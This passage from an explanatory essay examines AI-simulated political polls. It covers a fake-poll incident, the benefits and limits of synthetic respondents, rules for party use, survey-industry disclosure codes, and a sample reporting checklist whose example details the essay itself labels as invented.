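The nearest documented case involves invented poll numbers, with no indication that they came from an AI simulation. In August 2026 an unknown organization called Median Strategies posted fake polls of races in Wisconsin, Nevada and Los Angeles. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*, report that the campaign of the Los Angeles mayor, Karen Bass, shared the poll that put her about 12 points ahead. On the betting market Kalshi, the price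 of a bet on her winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes. The Wisconsin and Nevada numbers had no discernible effect. This suggests that a favorable number can spread quickly once a candidate promotes it, but a two-cent move in a thinly traded market is weak evidence of any effect on voters.

AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication. The Republican pollster Chris Wilson told Peoples and colleagues that it had "never been easier to make invented numbers look legitimate".

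Simulated polls could also contaminate later simulations. A model that searches the web for opinion data may find an unlabeled simulated result and treat it as a poll of real people, and later models may be trained on it. Agreement between two simulations would then offer little independent confirmation.

### The case for simulated respondents

The best argument for simulated polls is that many of their uses don't require replacing the public. Researchers can test a draft questionnaire on synthetic respondents to find ambiguous wording, or rules that send people to the wrong next question, and then confirm those faults by reading the questionnaire. Rothschild and colleagues consider this less risky than the other two uses they discuss, which are filling gaps in human data and replacing people altogether.

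Exploring messages is similar, as long as people test the results later. During the 2024 British election campaign, Ipsos published the reactions of personas it openly labeled as AI. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that four out of five personas came to prefer a candidate from a new party after reading local candidates' statements. Real voters probably don't switch that easily. Ipsos recommends the personas for early creative work and warns that they can't fully replicate human decisions.

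Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* adds that a model can answer questions nobody has asked before, explain its answers when asked follow-up questions and produce data on populations too small to survey well. The last benefit is doubtful because Rothschild and colleagues expect simulations to be less accurate for groups that are expensive to reach. Simulations would therefore probably save the most money on the groups where their errors are largest. They may still help a pollster decide which small groups to interview in larger numbers.

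Simulated polls are cheaper and faster than human surveys. Semafor reported that in 2024 Aaru charged less than a tenth of the price of a human survey and took at most a minute and a half. Some accuracy results are also encouraging. Lagonsin (2026), *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, describes research led by the London School of Economics and New York University that compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, using 7,755 British participants. The platform's results closely matched those of the human panels, but some of those panels were opt-in, so matching them is not the same as matching the public. Porter cites a 2025 study of Chilean opinion in which simulated answers were very accurate on some questions about trust, but accuracy varied widely across questions and groups.

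Simulation may also protect privacy, because a party can try out messages without collecting new political opinions from individuals. That benefit shrinks as personas become more detailed, since detailed personas usually come from real people's records. *Code in Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, a US trade body, warns that survey participants may not expect their answers to feed simulated respondents. It recommends telling people about this use in plain language and, if the original consent didn't cover it, checking whether older data are suitable.

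### Conditions for political parties

Novelli and colleagues turn these considerations into rules for simulated focus groups. A party should first ask what the group is for. If it wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, it needs a focus group of people, though AI may help the moderator. If it wants to compare messages or rehearse an opponent's attack, whether a simulated group is suitable depends on how much harm a wrong result could do.

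| Use of the result | Minimum basis for the simulation | What the party may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Invented personas, or personas built from data | List ideas and narrow them down |
| Reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas built from data, preferably checked with a few people | Inform the decision |
| Advertising, targeting and other high-stakes uses | Simulation calibrated with people | Choose what to test next; only human evidence can justify going ahead |

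In an imaginary example of the rules, a party has three messages, A, B and C. The simulation ranks A first, B second and C last. In groups of real swing voters, B does best, and the voters' doubts about A differ from those in the simulation. The party therefore prioritizes B.

The example also shows a weakness in the rules, which is that later human checks can't bring back a message the party has already discarded. If the party had kept only the message that did best in the simulation, it would never have tested B on people. A sensible extra rule is to include in every human test at least one message chosen at random from those dropped because of the simulation. If the dropped messages often do well, the party should stop using the simulation to narrow the list.

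Novelli and colleagues also name three uses that they would forbid however accurate the simulation is:

- simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it
- using synthetic respondents to refine messages that discourage targeted groups from voting
- refining disinformation on simulated focus groups

They acknowledge that stating these prohibitions doesn't ensure that people will follow them. Campaigns routinely study their opponents' supporters with ordinary polls, so parties are especially unlikely to accept the first prohibition.

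Campaign professionals disagree about how much simulation can do. Aaru's co-founder predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. Porter, writing in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* on the day of the 2026 midterms, accepts that simulated answers may be useful predictions. He thinks the danger is that they are plausible, since obviously ridiculous answers would fool nobody. He also thinks opinions about politics are harder to simulate than opinions about household products, which may barely change in six months.

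### What survey organizations require

AAPOR has the most specific rules. Its members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. Under the new definitions, researchers should not use "poll", "survey" or similar terms for data created by AI, and must identify every AI-generated case in a study of public opinion. Read strictly, the rules exclude even "simulated poll" in a headline, so "AI estimate of public opinion" would be safer.

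When researchers release results, the code requires them to disclose:

- the sponsor and the organization that did the work
- the exact questions, and any instructions to chatbots
- whether the sample was AI-generated, and how they generated the responses
- the number of human responses
- the tasks AI performed, and how people checked its work
- the limitations of the study, including those of the AI tools

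Researchers who didn't select people at random may publish a measure of precision only with a detailed account of the model behind it. Rothschild and colleagues, whose task force proposed the AI disclosures, also recommend against reporting the number of AI respondents, because it reveals little about quality. They put the model's name and version and the dates of use on a second list, which they urge journals to require. That is too lenient for a simulated poll, since changing the model can move the topline by many points. AAPOR plans to review its code more often than every five years to keep up with AI (AAPOR, 2026).

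The international code for market research, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), is mandatory for members of the research association ESOMAR. Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how much human oversight there is. When they publish, they must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played "a significant role", and both researcher and client must avoid "undue selectivity" in the findings. The code does not ban the word "poll". Marketing Mind reports that India's market research society set 1 April 2026 as the date for adopting the code.

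The British Polling Council requires its members to name the client behind any published political or social poll, but readers may still not learn who it was. According to PoliticsHome, three polls that JL Partners conducted for the party Reform UK appeared in the *Times* and the *Telegraph* without mentioning the party. Knowing the sponsor matters at least as much for a simulation, because the sponsor can cheaply pay for another attempt.

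Professional codes don't bind outsiders, so editors and aggregators have to ask for the same information themselves. This worked against Median Strategies, whose numbers the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne left out because the company hadn't supplied basic facts about who ran it or how it had found its respondents. But Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that the company could have invented plausible answers to her questions. A published prompt and model version are harder to fake because another researcher can run the prompt on that version and compare the results.

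### A reporting checklist

The statement that nobody was interviewed belongs in the headline or first sentence, because a reporter or reader can easily miss it elsewhere, as the Axios story shows. The other items can go in a note directly below the result. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Item | Example for the phone ban |
|---|---|
| No interviews | We interviewed no one. An AI model estimated how adults in Wisconsin would answer. |
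| Model and version | The provider's exact model identifier, the settings, and whether the model could search the web |
| Date | We ran the model on 12 October 2026. Its training data end in March 2026. |
| Source of the personas | 1,000 participants drawn by survey weight from a 2024 academic survey, with seven traits each |
| Full prompt | All six versions, word for word, with the topline from each and from every other model we tried |
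| From probabilities to ballots | One random draw per persona, with the seed. The average probability of yes was 49.75 percent. |
| Don't know | We offered it as a third answer. It received 12.5 percent, and we didn't adjust that figure. |
| Human validation | On 30 earlier state policy questions, the same setup missed a human panel's yes share by 7 points on average. |
| Sponsor | A parents' group that supports the ban paid for the work and saw the results before publication. |
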